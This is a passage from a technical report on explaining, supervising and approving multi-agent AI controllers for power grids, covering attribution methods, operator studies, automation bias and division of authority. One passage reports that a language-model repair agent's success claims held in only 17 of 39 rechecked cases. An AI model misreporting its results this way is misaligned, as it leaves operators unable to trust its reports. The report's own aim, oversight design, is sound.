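An explanation is faithful if it describes how the agent actually reached its decision. A convincing explanation can be unfaithful, and an operator cannot tell from the wording. *Self-CTRL* (2026), which deals with language models, considers an explanation useful if it helps someone predict what the model will do with related inputs.

Testers can apply this standard to grid agents. If the reason shown on the screen for the transfer is a current above 475 amperes on circuit 1, testers can rerun the agent with that current set to 470 amperes and everything else unchanged. If the agent still proposes the transfer, the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

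For rule-based agents, the software can display the rule that applied and the values that triggered it. This explanation is faithful as long as the display reads both from the running program. Neural networks have no such rules, so researchers have developed several substitutes.

### Feature attribution

Feature attribution divides a decision among the agent's inputs. The best-known method, SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), comes from a formula for sharing the proceeds of a joint effort fairly. The contribution of input $i$ is

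$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi})\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of inputs, $\pi$ is an order for revealing them, and $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of inputs revealed before input $i$. The function $v$ gives the agent's average output when only the inputs in brackets are known.

Suppose an agent requests 20 kilovars on average. The expected request rises to 120 if we know only that the voltage is low, to 60 if we know only that demand is high, and to 220 if we know both. Voltage adds 100 if it is considered first and 160 if it is considered second, so its contribution is the average, 130. Demand adds 40 if it is first and 100 if it is second, so its contribution is 70. The two contributions add up to 200, the full difference between this request and the average.

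The values of $v$ may be inexact even though the arithmetic is exact. To hide an input, many SHAP programs replace it with values from other moments. Low voltage and high demand usually occur together on a grid, so the program may test the agent on combinations that rarely occur, and the agent's behaviour in those cases does little to explain the real decision.

Agents trained by reinforcement learning pose another problem because their actions influence what they observe later. An input can matter a lot for one action but little for how well the agent controls the grid over a day. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) found in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* that earlier uses of Shapley values in reinforcement learning were incorrect or incomplete.

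Engineers can check some explanations of a model's output against known physics. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Power Systems* (2022) used SHAP values from a machine-learning model to derive how much the flow on each line changes when power enters the grid at a given point. Engineers can calculate these changes independently, so a mismatch would reveal a bad model or a bad explanation. This check works for a model that predicts flows, but not for an agent's choice of action, because no physical law determines which action the agent should choose.

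Operators can also misread the scores. *A Defense-Aware Explainable AI Framework for Feature-Level Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) observes that studies often treat inputs with high scores as critical parts of the system. A high score for line 11 means that the agent's output depends heavily on the reading from that line, but the line itself may be in no danger.

SHAP is probably more useful to testers than to an operator with a minute to decide. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025), a study of an industrial compressed-air system, plots SHAP values against the inputs to check whether the controller's responses are physically plausible. A grid team could use similar plots to find an agent that requests more reactive power as the voltage rises.

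### Decision trees that imitate an agent

A decision tree reaches an action through a series of yes-or-no questions, so a person can follow each step. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a neural network to switch equipment on the simulated 14-bus grid. They recorded its choices whenever a line exceeded 85% of its limit, then trained a tree with 100 end points to imitate those choices.

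The tree chose the same action as the network in 78.3% of test states. This figure overstates how well the tree imitates the network, because the network mostly used two of its 219 possible actions and the tree had little variety to learn. The network relied mainly on line loading, while the tree relied mainly on which busbar each element was connected to. An operator who used the tree to explain the network would therefore expect the wrong action more than a fifth of the time, and would often be given the wrong reason even when the action was correct.

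However, the tree controlled the grid better than the network, surviving to the end in 59 of 100 three-week test episodes, compared with 37 for the network. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the network had not finished learning and that its remaining randomness led to some poor choices. A utility could therefore discard the network and run the tree, and the explanation would then be faithful because the tree itself would choose the actions. Even so, a person would need time to read a path of up to 18 questions, and the tree wasn't always safe, since in one episode it briefly loaded a line to more than 120% of its limit.

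A simpler replacement for a network usually performs worse. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) used data from Norther, a Belgian offshore wind farm, to simulate a controller that reduces the charges for deviating from scheduled output. The original network cut these charges by 93% and an interpretable replacement cut them by 82%, so the remaining charges were about two and a half times as high with the replacement. An owner might accept the higher charges for a controller whose decisions staff can justify. Both studies simulated a single controller, so neither tested whether a tree can reproduce the messages and joint decisions of several agents.

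### What-if questions

One kind of what-if question asks how the grid would respond to a different action. An operator can answer it with a power-flow simulator, and the answer is as accurate as the grid model. However, it explains only the effects of an action, not why the agent chose the action it did.

The operator can also ask what would have led to a different decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Power System Optimisation*, Fritz and Bukhsh (2025) answer questions such as "Why was this generator not dispatched?" by finding the smallest change in demand that would have altered the result. The search can be slow because each candidate change requires solving the original problem again, but they found that data from previously solved cases can speed it up considerably.

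In the example with microgrids A, B and C, the smallest change that would have stopped the action is a voltage rise of 0.01 per unit at B. B's voltage would then be 0.95 and no longer count as low, so the group would not meet its rule that two of the three agents must measure a low voltage. An operator could not tell from the average voltage or the planned kilovars that the decision was this close. Since B's agent also proposed waiting, the operator might well wait.

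Such an answer is faithful if the software reruns the same version of every agent with the changed input. Rerunning only B's agent is not enough, because A's agent would have received a different message from B and might also have acted differently. The log therefore has to store each agent's inputs, messages and software version.

### Language-model summaries

A language model can condense a long log into two readable sentences, but the summary can contain errors that are hard to see. The simplest errors are in the numbers. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) tested how well three models could calculate power flows on standard test grids. On the 118-bus grid, the average error per line was between 54 and 99 MW without a conventional solver and less than 0.003 MW with one. Newer models may calculate better, but there is little reason to rely on their calculations when a permission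 layer can insert the solver's numbers directly.

Errors in reasoning about the grid are harder to prevent. *PS-HalluBench* (2026) put 200 power-system questions to ten language models without such tools, and they answered 39.35% correctly. They did particularly badly on limit checks, grid layout and numerical analysis. *PowerBench* (2026) found that several leading models did reasonably well on tasks about one device but struggled when the analysis covered several. This could be a problem for multi-agent controllers, because the summary has to combine the actions of many devices.

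An accurate summary can also mislead by leaving things out. "A and B are supporting a low voltage" is true, but it omits that the agents ignored C. To avoid this, the screen could fill in fixed fields, such as discounted agents and disagreements, directly from the log, and the language model could write only the text around them. To check the stated reason, testers can give the model two logs that differ only in the reason for the action. If both summaries give the same reason, the model is not basing it on the log.

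The same caution applies when an agent reports success. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* also describes a language-model agent that tries to repair faults on simulated grids. The researchers checked each repair by rerunning the power-flow solver instead of accepting the agent's account, and found that the agent had fully succeeded in 17 of 39 cases. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026) likewise scores agents on claims that pass an engineering check, however convincing their text. A control-room screen should show "voltage restored" only when a measurement confirms it.

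### Ranked options and the TenneT evaluation

The operator may learn more from a comparison of options than from an explanation of one recommendation. For the overload on circuit 1, the list could look like this:

| Option | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Move 120 amperes to circuit 2 | Leaves 140 amperes spare on circuit 1 | Two switching operations; circuit 2 has only 80 amperes spare |
| Discharge the battery | No switching | The battery may be empty before the evening peak |
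| Wait | No wear or cost | Likely overload at 17:30 |

GridOptions, a tool at the Dutch transmission company TenneT, helps operators plan changes to the grid's layout up to a day ahead to relieve overloaded lines. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues (2024) explain in *GridOptions Tool* that it first screens the relevant layouts with fast power-flow calculations. It then searches for strategies that differ from one another and strike different balances between security and simplicity. Without the requirement for variety, the operator might see several nearly identical plans.

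A list like this represents trade-offs accurately if it shows the scores the tool actually used. It can't show options the search missed, so an operator should be able to add a missing option and have the tool evaluate it.

Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested GridOptions with all eight of its users, all senior operators. In individual sessions in the control room, each operator worked through 11 small tasks and completed a questionnaire on trust. Three of them then worked freely on larger tasks and rated the workload and usability.

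| Measure | Score out of 100 | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 90 | 8 |
| Trust | 69.2 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Reported workload | 0 | 3 |

Four operators completed every small task without help, and the other four needed some, mostly with the substation drawings. The three operators in the second round followed nearly identical steps. They looked for congested hours, checked which lines were overloaded, compared strategies and then opened the switching plan, though they sometimes skipped this last step because they already knew the plan.

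The results show that experienced operators can navigate the tool. They provide much less evidence about the quality of the operators' decisions, because task success measured whether operators took the correct steps in the interface. The workload score is also weak evidence, since two of the three operators were chosen for their excellent results in the first round and nobody was working under pressure.

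More importantly, no task contained poor advice, so the study can't show whether operators would catch it. Viebahn and colleagues recognize this and suggest testing it. GridOptions also only gives advice and is not a multi-agent controller, so the operators never had to interpret agents that disagreed. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) adds that the tool still needs a way to quantify uncertainty.

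### The Pacific Northwest pilot

*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) offers a better method, though its pilot at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory had only one participant. The pilot tested ACAT, an early neural-network tool that recommends how to prevent limit violations after the loss of a line or transformer. In a replica control room, the participant solved seven problems on a simulated 118-bus grid, both with ACAT and with written procedures alone.

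The researchers measured several things that a questionnaire would miss:

- the time to a solution
- how much the participant changed the grid to reach it
- any violations that remained
- variation in the participant's heartbeat, which tends to fall as mental effort rises

They also collected ratings of trust and workload and interviewed the participant.

The measures often disagreed, which is a good reason to use all of them. In one medium-difficulty problem, the participant took about 15 minutes with ACAT and 8 without it, and rated the workload higher with ACAT, but the solution changed the grid only half as much. The participant still trusted ACAT less than the procedures. In four of the seven problems, however, the participant changed the grid more with ACAT than without it.

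The interview revealed faults that no accuracy score would have shown. ACAT identified locations by bus number, but operators know substations by name, so the participant had to translate each recommendation. ACAT also too often recommended disconnecting customers, which operators treat as a last resort. The participant solved every problem without disconnecting any customers, and said that interpreting the advice took longer than solving the problem alone.

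One participant found a complete solution on the study console but then carried out fewer actions on the simulated SCADA console, leaving a violation in place. An interface could prevent this mistake by transferring the tested plan to the control console and warning the operator if a step is missing.

A single participant can't show whether ACAT helps operators in general. The participant also saw every problem at least twice and solved one from memory, so the times partly reflect practice. A larger study could give each operator one set of problems with the tool and a different, equally difficult set without it.

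### Whether explanations improve decisions

Many studies of explanations measure how people feel about them. One experiment in *Contrastive Explanations of Centralized Multi-agent Optimization Solutions* (2023), for example, compared two kinds of explanation by measuring participants' satisfaction and desire to complain. Experiments that measure accuracy give mixed results, and the ones below come from outside power grids.

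*Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2025) is the most encouraging study. Thirty people diagnosed anomalies with an AI agent, once with explanations and once without. They performed better and had more trust and confidence with explanations. The agent's accuracy differed between three groups but had no significant effect on trust. With only ten people in each group, a real effect could have gone undetected, but it would be worrying if people trusted an inaccurate agent about as much as an accurate one.

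Two other experiments found that explanations can make people follow bad advice. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that clinicians resisted incorrect AI advice best when they saw only the prediction. They relied on the AI more if they saw an explanation before forming their own view. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes a test in which people screened entries to a social-impact competition. Recommendations alone improved their decisions. Adding a written justification made them more likely to follow the recommendations but did not improve the results.

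Recognizing an unsafe agent is even harder. *xSRL* (2024) asked 270 people about safe and unsafe agents in a simple navigation task. Their answers about unsafe agents were 48% correct with explanations of individual decisions and 60% correct with a summary of the agent's overall behaviour. Combining the two brought no further improvement. For safe agents, answers were 77% correct with the combination. Operators may therefore struggle to recognize a generally unreliable agent from a screen that explains only the current command, and they should also be able to see the agent's record.

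The written justifications in the competition experiment are more like a language-model summary than a table of options, so a utility should be most careful with persuasive text. When congestion is forecast hours ahead, the interface can prompt operators for their own assessment before showing the agents' choice. This isn't practical when an action is due in 60 seconds.

A test of the screen should include bad advice and count accepted bad advice and rejected good advice separately. Suppose 90% of the advice is good. Without explanations, operators accept 80% of the good advice and reject 80% of the bad. With explanations, they accept 95% of the good advice but reject only 60% of the bad. The share of correct decisions rises from 80% to 91.5%, but operators accept twice as much bad advice. That may be acceptable for small voltage adjustments but would be dangerous for switching.

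Testers should base some of the bad advice on faults in how agents interact. They could recreate the mistake at Chattanooga, where the group discounted an accurate reading, and measure how often operators notice the error before the agents act.

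## Dividing authority between agents and human supervisors

An operator who notices a bad command can stop it only if the agents wait for approval or leave the operator time to step in. Before the agents go into service, the utility therefore has to decide which actions a person must approve, who can override whom, and how many agents one person can supervise.

### Approval, veto or review

In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale of automation, and three of its levels cover most decisions about grid agents. An agent that needs approval acts only if a person agrees. An agent subject to a veto announces the action and goes ahead unless a person objects in time. An agent subject to review acts first and reports afterwards. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) distinguishes more broadly between a human in the loop, who takes part in most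 decisions, and a human on the loop, who takes over only when something unexpected happens.

Approval and veto differ most when the operator doesn't answer, because an action that needs approval is then blocked, while one that is only open to veto goes ahead. An operator who is on the phone during a storm may miss every veto window, so a veto suits only actions that would do little harm if nobody were watching.

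How to divide authority depends on how fast the action has to happen, whether anyone can reverse it, and how bad the result could be. Speed comes first because there may be no time for a human to approve the action. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) defines a "last time to decide", which is the deadline minus the time the action needs to take effect. In the earlier example, circuit 1 will overload at 17:30. If closing switch S, confirming it and opening switch T takes five minutes, the last time to decide is 17:25. An operator who needs ten minutes to check the plan must receive it by 17:15. If the agents ask for approval at 17:24, the operator has one minute to decide, which is too short to check the plan properly.

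Reversibility concerns the effects of an action as well as the equipment. A switch can reopen in a second, but that doesn't help a line worker it has already injured. For consequence, the team should consider the worst result that the permission layer would still allow, not the expected one. Applied to the invented circuits, this gives:

| Action | Time available | Reversal | Worst result | Authority |
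|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change one inverter by up to 50 kilovars | Seconds | Seconds | Slightly wrong voltage | Review |
| Joint voltage support of up to 400 kilovars | One minute | 30 seconds | Voltage at the edge of its range | Veto |
| Move 120 amperes to circuit 2 | Half an hour | Possible until demand grows | Overload, then an outage | Approval |
| Re-energize a line after a fault | Several minutes or more | Impossible if someone is hurt | Death | Approval, after the crew confirms that it is clear |
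| Disconnect customers to stop a collapse | Seconds | Minutes to hours | Thousands without supply | Automatic, under a plan that people approved beforehand |

The last action happens too fast for a human to approve it first, and reviewing it afterward can't undo any serious harm it causes, so the utility has to authorize it in advance or forbid it.

Existing tools divide authority differently. Swissgrid's automatic tool buys balancing energy without operator approval, while TenneT's GridOptions leaves every action to the operator. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* classes GridOptions as full human control. It recommends introducing such tools gradually and considering more advanced modes only after the current one has proved reliable.

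Authority can also change during the day. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* treats autonomy as a continuum along which a system can move as conditions change. On a grid, it would be safer to let software lower the agents' authority but require a person to raise it. Otherwise the agents might gain authority because the operator is overloaded, and operators tend to be overloaded when conditions are least like those in which the agents were tested.

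### Who may override whom

A large utility may have local agents, area coordinators that divide work among them, a distribution operator who runs the local network, and a transmission operator who runs the high-voltage grid. The coordinators can be software, but the two operators are people.

| Level | Decides | May override |
|---|---|---|
| Local agent | Settings of its own device, within limits | No other agent |
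| Area coordinator | How the agents in one area share a task | The targets of those agents |
| Distribution operator | Limits, switching, and which agents may run | Coordinators and agents on the distribution network |
| Transmission operator | What the wider grid needs from each distribution network | The distribution operator's plans, except where safety or equipment is at risk |

The exception in the last row already exists in NERC's operating standards, which require a distribution company to follow its transmission operator's instructions unless doing so is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. If the transmission operator asks for 5 MW from batteries and the local circuits can carry only 3 MW, the distribution company should deliver 3 MW and explain why.

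The transmission operator should send such requests to the distribution operator, not to the batteries. A battery controlled by both could discharge at 16:00 to help the wider grid and be empty when circuit 1 needs it at 17:30. Mussi and colleagues explain that operating rules set in advance which operator leads when a problem crosses a boundary, for instance by geographic area or by escalation to management. The agents' software needs to include the same rules.

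Air traffic control divides authority in a similar way. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), controllers can immediately override or ignore an AI recommendation in their own sector, while supervisors watch for conflicts between sectors and monitor the controllers' workload. A grid control room could give its shift supervisor a similar supervisory role, with the authority to return agents to advisory mode when the operator has too much to do.

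Protection relays and safety tags should take precedence over every agent and human supervisor. Relays act regardless of anyone's orders, and nobody, whatever their rank, may override a safety tag to carry out an agent's command.

An override also has to last. If an operator opens a switch and an agent closes it five minutes later because it still detects an overload, the operator has only delayed the agent. The override should stay in force until the operator, or someone with higher authority, releases it. It should also stop neighbouring agents from producing the same effect by another route.

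### What the other agents do when one stops

Suppose microgrids A, B and C again measure 0.92, 0.94 and 0.96 per unit and are about to supply 150, 90 and 30 kilovars. The operator stops A's agent because of a fault in its battery. If the software also removes A from the group, the average of B and C is 0.95, which is not below the threshold, so they supply no reactive power even though customers at A still have 0.92. Stopping an agent's commands should therefore not automatically discard its measurements. The operator needs a separate control for ignoring an agent's measurements when a sensor is broken.

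B and C continue with A's reading still in the average. They can increase their support up to their fixed shares of 133 and 44 kilovars, but that replaces only 57 of the 150 kilovars A would have supplied. They should then report the shortfall to the operator and leave A's share unused.

Whether B and C should replace any of A's support depends on why the operator stopped A. If the voltage was already too high, extra support from the others would defeat the override. The stop command therefore needs to specify whether it applies only to A or to the same action by the whole group. If A was already supplying power when it stopped, the others should hold their settings until A's inverter has reached its fallback, so that they don't try to correct a voltage that is still changing.

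### The operator's final input and the need for speed

NERC insisted in a 2024 white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations that the operator should have the final input. This is sensible because operators know things that are missing from the data, and someone has to answer for the result. Marot and colleagues argued in their 2020 paper on hypervision that only people can reasonably provide the coordination, responsibility, accountability and explanations that running a large grid requires. *A Taxonomy of Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a common arrangement in which agents handle routine work and a person always decides on critical actions.

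The opposing argument is that operators can be too slow. Spain lost more than 2,500 MW in about 78 seconds, and an operator who takes 45 seconds per request could have finished only one in that time. Grids already rely on automatic load shedding for such cases, but the relays that carry it out follow a few fixed settings that engineers can check completely. Accepting automatic action from these relays does not by itself justify accepting it from a neural network whose behaviour is much harder to predict.

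Limits set in advance can satisfy most of both positions. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) develops the idea from Sheridan's account of supervisory control, in which a supervisor plans the work, instructs the automation, monitors it, intervenes and learns from the result. Much of this happens before or after the action. On a grid, the operator's final input could be a standing order issued at 16:00 for the evening peak:

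- The agents may add up to 400 kilovars in total and may not operate switches.
- Every battery keeps at least 30% of its charge.
- The operator gets a warning when the agents have used 300 kilovars.
- The authority ends at 21:00, or earlier if a crew starts work, the grid layout changes or the link to SCADA fails.

An operator who signs the order at 16:00 cannot know what will happen at 19:00, so the conditions for ending the agents' authority matter as much as the limits on it. If that operator goes home at 18:00, the next one should have to renew the order. Otherwise, the agents will be working under limits that nobody on duty has considered.

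*Anticipatory Human Oversight* also draws on a philosophical account of meaningful human control, which has two conditions. Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons, and tracing means that its actions lead back to a person who understood what it could do. A utility can test both. If the operator lowers the limit to 200 kilovars, the agents' total should fall accordingly, and an investigator should be able to find out who set the limit and what that person knew. Sheridan's account assumes a process with a clear ground truth, such as a measured voltage, so it suits voltage agents well but fits a language-model agent less well if the instruction is open to interpretation.

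A strict reading of NERC's position would still exclude this arrangement because no person confirms each command. That reading would effectively ban agents from taking actions that must happen within seconds.

### Forty agents and one operator

Requiring human approval for each command also creates too much work. Suppose a control room supervises 40 agents, each making three requests an hour, and an operator needs 45 seconds to read and answer each request. The 120 requests would take 90 minutes of attention every hour, which is more than one operator could give even with no other duties.

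The table compares several remedies and shows how long it takes to clear 40 requests that arrive together after a disturbance, assuming all the requests are too large for automatic approval.

| Method | Attention per hour | Time to clear 40 large requests |
|---|---|---|
| One operator approves each request | 90 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Groups of six, 90 seconds per group | 30 minutes | 10.5 minutes |
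| Thresholds that let 85% through automatically | 13.5 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Thresholds, then groups of three, 60 seconds each (groups of six in a disturbance) | 6 minutes | 10.5 minutes |
| Three operators | 30 minutes each | 10.5 minutes |

Thresholds save the most time on an ordinary day but may save none in a disturbance. Like the permission layer's limits, they have to apply to the agents' combined effect on each circuit. They also have to cover the total over time, so that agents can't stay under them by splitting one large action into several small ones.

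Grouping commands helps in both situations, but a bad command may go unnoticed among good ones. A group should contain only commands with the same purpose on the same part of the grid. The screen should list any unusual command separately and let the operator remove it without rejecting the rest.

Adding staff is the most expensive solution. Covering one position day and night takes about five employees, so adding two positions means hiring about ten. The three operators, like the permission layer, also need one shared record of what they have approved.

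Average workload hides the waiting time. If requests arrive at random and each takes $s$ seconds, the average wait before the operator starts on one is

$$W = \frac{s\,\rho}{2(1-\rho)}$$

where $\rho$ is the share of time the operator is busy. With 60 requests an hour at 45 seconds each, $\rho$ is 0.75 and the wait is 68 seconds, already too long for an action due in one minute. At 72 requests an hour it is over three minutes. This assumes that the operator does nothing else, so in practice requests should take up far less than three quarters of anyone's time.

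Adomaitis and Janson, AI researchers at the Swedish institute RISE, argue that people should be able to intervene at the right level and the right time, rather than approve every small step.

### Why people stop checking

An operator with enough time may still approve requests without reading them. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of looking for other evidence. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with an automated aid and some without. The instruments were always correct, and the students knew this. When the aid failed to report an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid made a recommendation that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

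Trained operators may do better than students, but automation affects people's awareness in many kinds of work. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) summarizes the research, including a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues. More automation improves routine performance and often lowers workload, but it reduces situation awareness, meaning a person's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next. It also makes people worse at recovering when the automation fails. In a 1995 experiment by Endsley and Kiris, people who had relied on an expert system for a navigation task were slower to make decisions after it broke down, probably because they had been watching passively.

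Good results from grid agents in normal operation can hide a growing problem. As the agents improve, operators get less practice, and it becomes harder for them to take over when the agents do fail.

Records make it hard to tell whether an operator is approving requests without checking them. If one request in 500 is bad, an operator who approves everything is right 99.8% of the time. With 120 requests an hour, a bad one arrives about every four hours. A utility can measure attention directly by inserting test requests with known faults, which the permission layer blocks from reaching any equipment. Airports similarly insert images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. If an operator catches 26 of 40 faulty requests, the utility should not count human approval as a reliable safeguard. The utility can also look at answer times, since an operator who answers in four seconds cannot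 have done a check that takes 45 seconds.

Having agents ask for fewer approvals may be the best way to get operators to read each request. An operator who gets six requests a shift, each requiring a real decision, has more reason to read them than one who gets hundreds.

### Alarms that failed silently

Veto and review depend on the operator hearing about problems. On 14 August 2003, the energy management system at FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio, stopped delivering new alarms at about 14:14, according to BTW Media. SCADA kept collecting much valid data, but the operators didn't know that the alarms had failed and did not start checking the measurements by hand.

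NERC's technical report, *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, explains why nobody told the operators that the alarms had failed. The alarm program was stuck in an infinite loop, and the company had no regular diagnostics to reveal this. The computer support staff noticed when two servers later failed, but they were unaware of the alarm failure until at least 14:54. They did not tell the operators about the server failure or fully test the critical functions after restarting the system.

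Between 15:05 and 15:41, three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and tripped. FirstEnergy's operators saw nothing unusual on their screen, although neighbouring companies telephoned about problems. The cascade began shortly after 16:05 and cut off power to some 50 million people. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*, investigators concluded that FirstEnergy could have prevented it by disconnecting part of its system in the Cleveland area. The operators had the authority to do that but lacked the information that would have led them to use it.

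The alarm failure was one of several causes. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout* also faults the company for not routinely using an effective analysis of how the next failure would affect the grid. BTW Media lists poor tree management and weak support from the organizations that oversaw the region's grid.

Supervising agents by exception recreates this danger, because the operator sees a quiet screen both when the agents are doing well and when their messages are not arriving. Reducing the operator's workload makes these cases harder to tell apart. If an operator normally gets 18 requests an hour at random times, the probability of 20 minutes of silence by chance is only 0.25%, so the silence is a warning sign. At six requests an hour, the probability is 14%, so the same silence is only weak evidence of a problem.

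The system therefore needs regular tests of the whole path an alarm takes from an agent to the operator's screen. FirstEnergy's servers were still running when the alarm program got stuck, so a check that the computer was on would have found nothing wrong. A better check sends a test alarm along the whole path every minute and uses a separate program to confirm that it arrived. If it doesn't arrive, another system should alert the operator, and the agents should fall back to narrower limits that don't depend on anyone watching.

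### A competition in warning the operator

Agents could also warn the operator when they are likely to fail. RTE and its partners tested this in the 2021 Learning to Run a Power Network competition, described in *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021). About 100 participants entered agents that ran a simulated grid for 24 separate weeks while an opponent disconnected a line about once a day. Warnings counted for 30% of the score and operating cost for 70%.

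The organizers limited demands on the operator's attention by giving each agent an alarm budget. Each alarm used one point, and the budget refilled at 1.5 points a day, up to a maximum of three. An agent with a full budget could send three alarms in quick succession but then had to wait 16 hours before sending another.

A warning counted if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before a blackout, and 35 minutes was ideal. Any later, and a person would have no time to study the problem. The paper gives the score for a valid warning as

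$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{|35 - a|}{25}\right)F$$

where $a$ is the number of minutes before the blackout and $F$ is 1 if the agent named the right one of three areas and 0.67 if it didn't. An agent got 100 points for avoiding a blackout and −200 for failing without a valid warning. The published results fit a slightly more generous version, with the fraction squared. A warning 45 minutes ahead in the wrong area, for example, scored 56 points instead of 40.

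The two best agents each survived 16 of the 24 weeks:

| | Winner | Second place |
|---|---|---|
| Blackouts with a valid warning | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Time with too little budget for an alarm | 1.5% | 10% |
| Warning score | 51.9 | 31.2 |

The winner looked as many as four steps ahead and raised an alarm only if it found no sequence of actions that would relieve an overload. The second agent reacted to overloads more quickly and used up its budget sooner. In one week it sent its last alarm 75 minutes before the blackout, too early to count, and had no budget left for another.

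Six of the seven missed warnings came only ten minutes before the blackout, often after the opponent had disconnected an important line. The scores also imply that only one of the nine valid warnings named the right area, which is no better than guessing. Most alarms did not precede a blackout. The winner ran the grid for about 132 days in total, so it sent roughly 83 alarms, of which five were valid warnings. Some of the others may have marked real dangers that the agent then averted, but an operator would have had to investigate them all.

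Marot and colleagues then tested simple alarm rules on 24 month-long scenarios, all of which ended in a blackout. A rule based on overloads and disconnected lines gave valid warnings in 14 scenarios for a controller that does nothing and in 10 for an expert system. Adding a simulation of the next line failure raised these counts to 21 and 13. The expert system's failures were harder to predict because it had already solved the easy problems. Better agents may therefore need better warning methods, and a utility should re-test the warnings whenever it improves the agents.

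No operators took part in the competition and an alarm did not change what happened next, so the competition measured whether an agent can foresee its own failure, not whether a person could use the warning. It also involved only one agent at a time. If 40 agents each had this alarm budget, they could send 60 alarms a day, so a multi-agent controller would need a shared budget and a rule for which agent may raise an alarm.

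### A director of several agents

Warnings still leave the operator waiting for something to go wrong. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, a paper from the AI4REALNET project, argues that people are poorly suited to this job because vigilance falls quickly, fatigue rises and unused skills fade. It proposes making the operator a "director" who gives directions to one or more agents. The agents then divide the work, either through a lead agent or among themselves.

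They give the example of reducing the load in one region by 20%, with an explanation of how local generators and rerouted power would achieve it. On the invented circuits, a director might ask the agents to keep both circuits below 475 amperes until 21:00 and to use batteries before switches. The agents would negotiate who does what and show the director the plan. The director could then change the priorities instead of approving dozens of separate commands.

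A direction can be ambiguous, unlike a command to one switch. For example, agents told to reduce a region's load by 20% could do so by disconnecting customers. Agents should restate each direction as measurable targets and limits before acting, and the permission layer still has to check the resulting commands.

According to CORDIS, the project has developed agents that negotiate under human supervision and has defined the director's role. The evidence for that role still comes mainly from research into passive supervision rather than trials with directors in control rooms. A trial could test operators as directors and as approvers on the same simulated evening, make one agent fail, and compare how quickly they notice the failure and recover from it in each role.

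A supervisor who directs the agents must also be able to work without them. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* requires that, after a fault, people can return to lower levels of automation and control the system in the finest detail. Someone who has given only general directions for a year may no longer be able to do that well, so operators would need regular shifts or simulator sessions in which they do the switching themselves.

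## Approval, monitoring and re-testing after changes

An approval covers one version of the agents, on one grid, with a set level of authority, and all three change over time. Developers retrain agents, customers install solar panels, and a utility that trusts its agents gives them more authority. So the utility needs someone to judge the first version, a way to notice when that judgement is out of date, and rules for how much to retest after a change.

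### The closest existing model

North American transmission companies already need approval for some automatic systems, called remedial action schemes. These detect a specified condition, such as the loss of a line, and take a planned step, such as reducing a power station's output so that the remaining lines don't overload. NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023), a mandatory standard numbered PRC-012-2, sets the rules. It was in force in August 2026 with no successor scheduled, according to *Standards Update* (Coyne, 2026), a presentation by Texas RE, which enforces NERC's standards in Texas.

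The scheme's owner sends a file to the reliability coordinator, which oversees the transmission grid over a wide area. The coordinator has four months to review it, and the owner must resolve every reliability issue the coordinator raises before putting the scheme into service. NERC gave this job to the coordinator because the coordinator has the widest view of the grid and is less likely to have a business interest in the result. NERC also recommends a panel of experts in planning, operations, protection, telecommunications and equipment.

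The reviewers consider two kinds of single failure. If a faulty component triggers the scheme at the wrong time, the grid must stay stable, avoid a cascade, and keep line loading and voltage within limits. If a component fails when the scheme is needed, the grid must still perform as well as the rules require for that event. Schemes that could not cause a cascade or instability count as "limited impact" and are exempt from both conditions.

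The file for a multi-agent controller could start from the same list:

| Required by PRC-012-2 | Addition for a multi-agent controller |
|---|---|
| Maps and diagrams of the scheme | Communication links, and any server or program that agents share |
| Conditions it responds to, and its actions | Range of conditions in training and testing; actions the permission layer allows |
| Dated studies of its performance | Results on unseen scenarios, including failed runs |
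| Effects of a single malfunction or failure | Effects of one false agent, and of a bug in software that all agents run |
| Interactions with other schemes and protection | Interactions between agents, up to the largest permitted number |
| Detection logic and settings | Exact version of each agent, with its gains and limits |
| Description of the functional test | Events that require new tests; how to return to the previous version |

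PRC-012-2 protects the high-voltage grid, so it would not normally cover a distribution-circuit controller like the one at Chattanooga. A utility can still use the standard's method by appointing reviewers who did not build the agents, including at least one operator. The reviewers should run some of the tests themselves, because written records proved unreliable at both Odessa and Chattanooga.

### Where the model fits learning agents poorly

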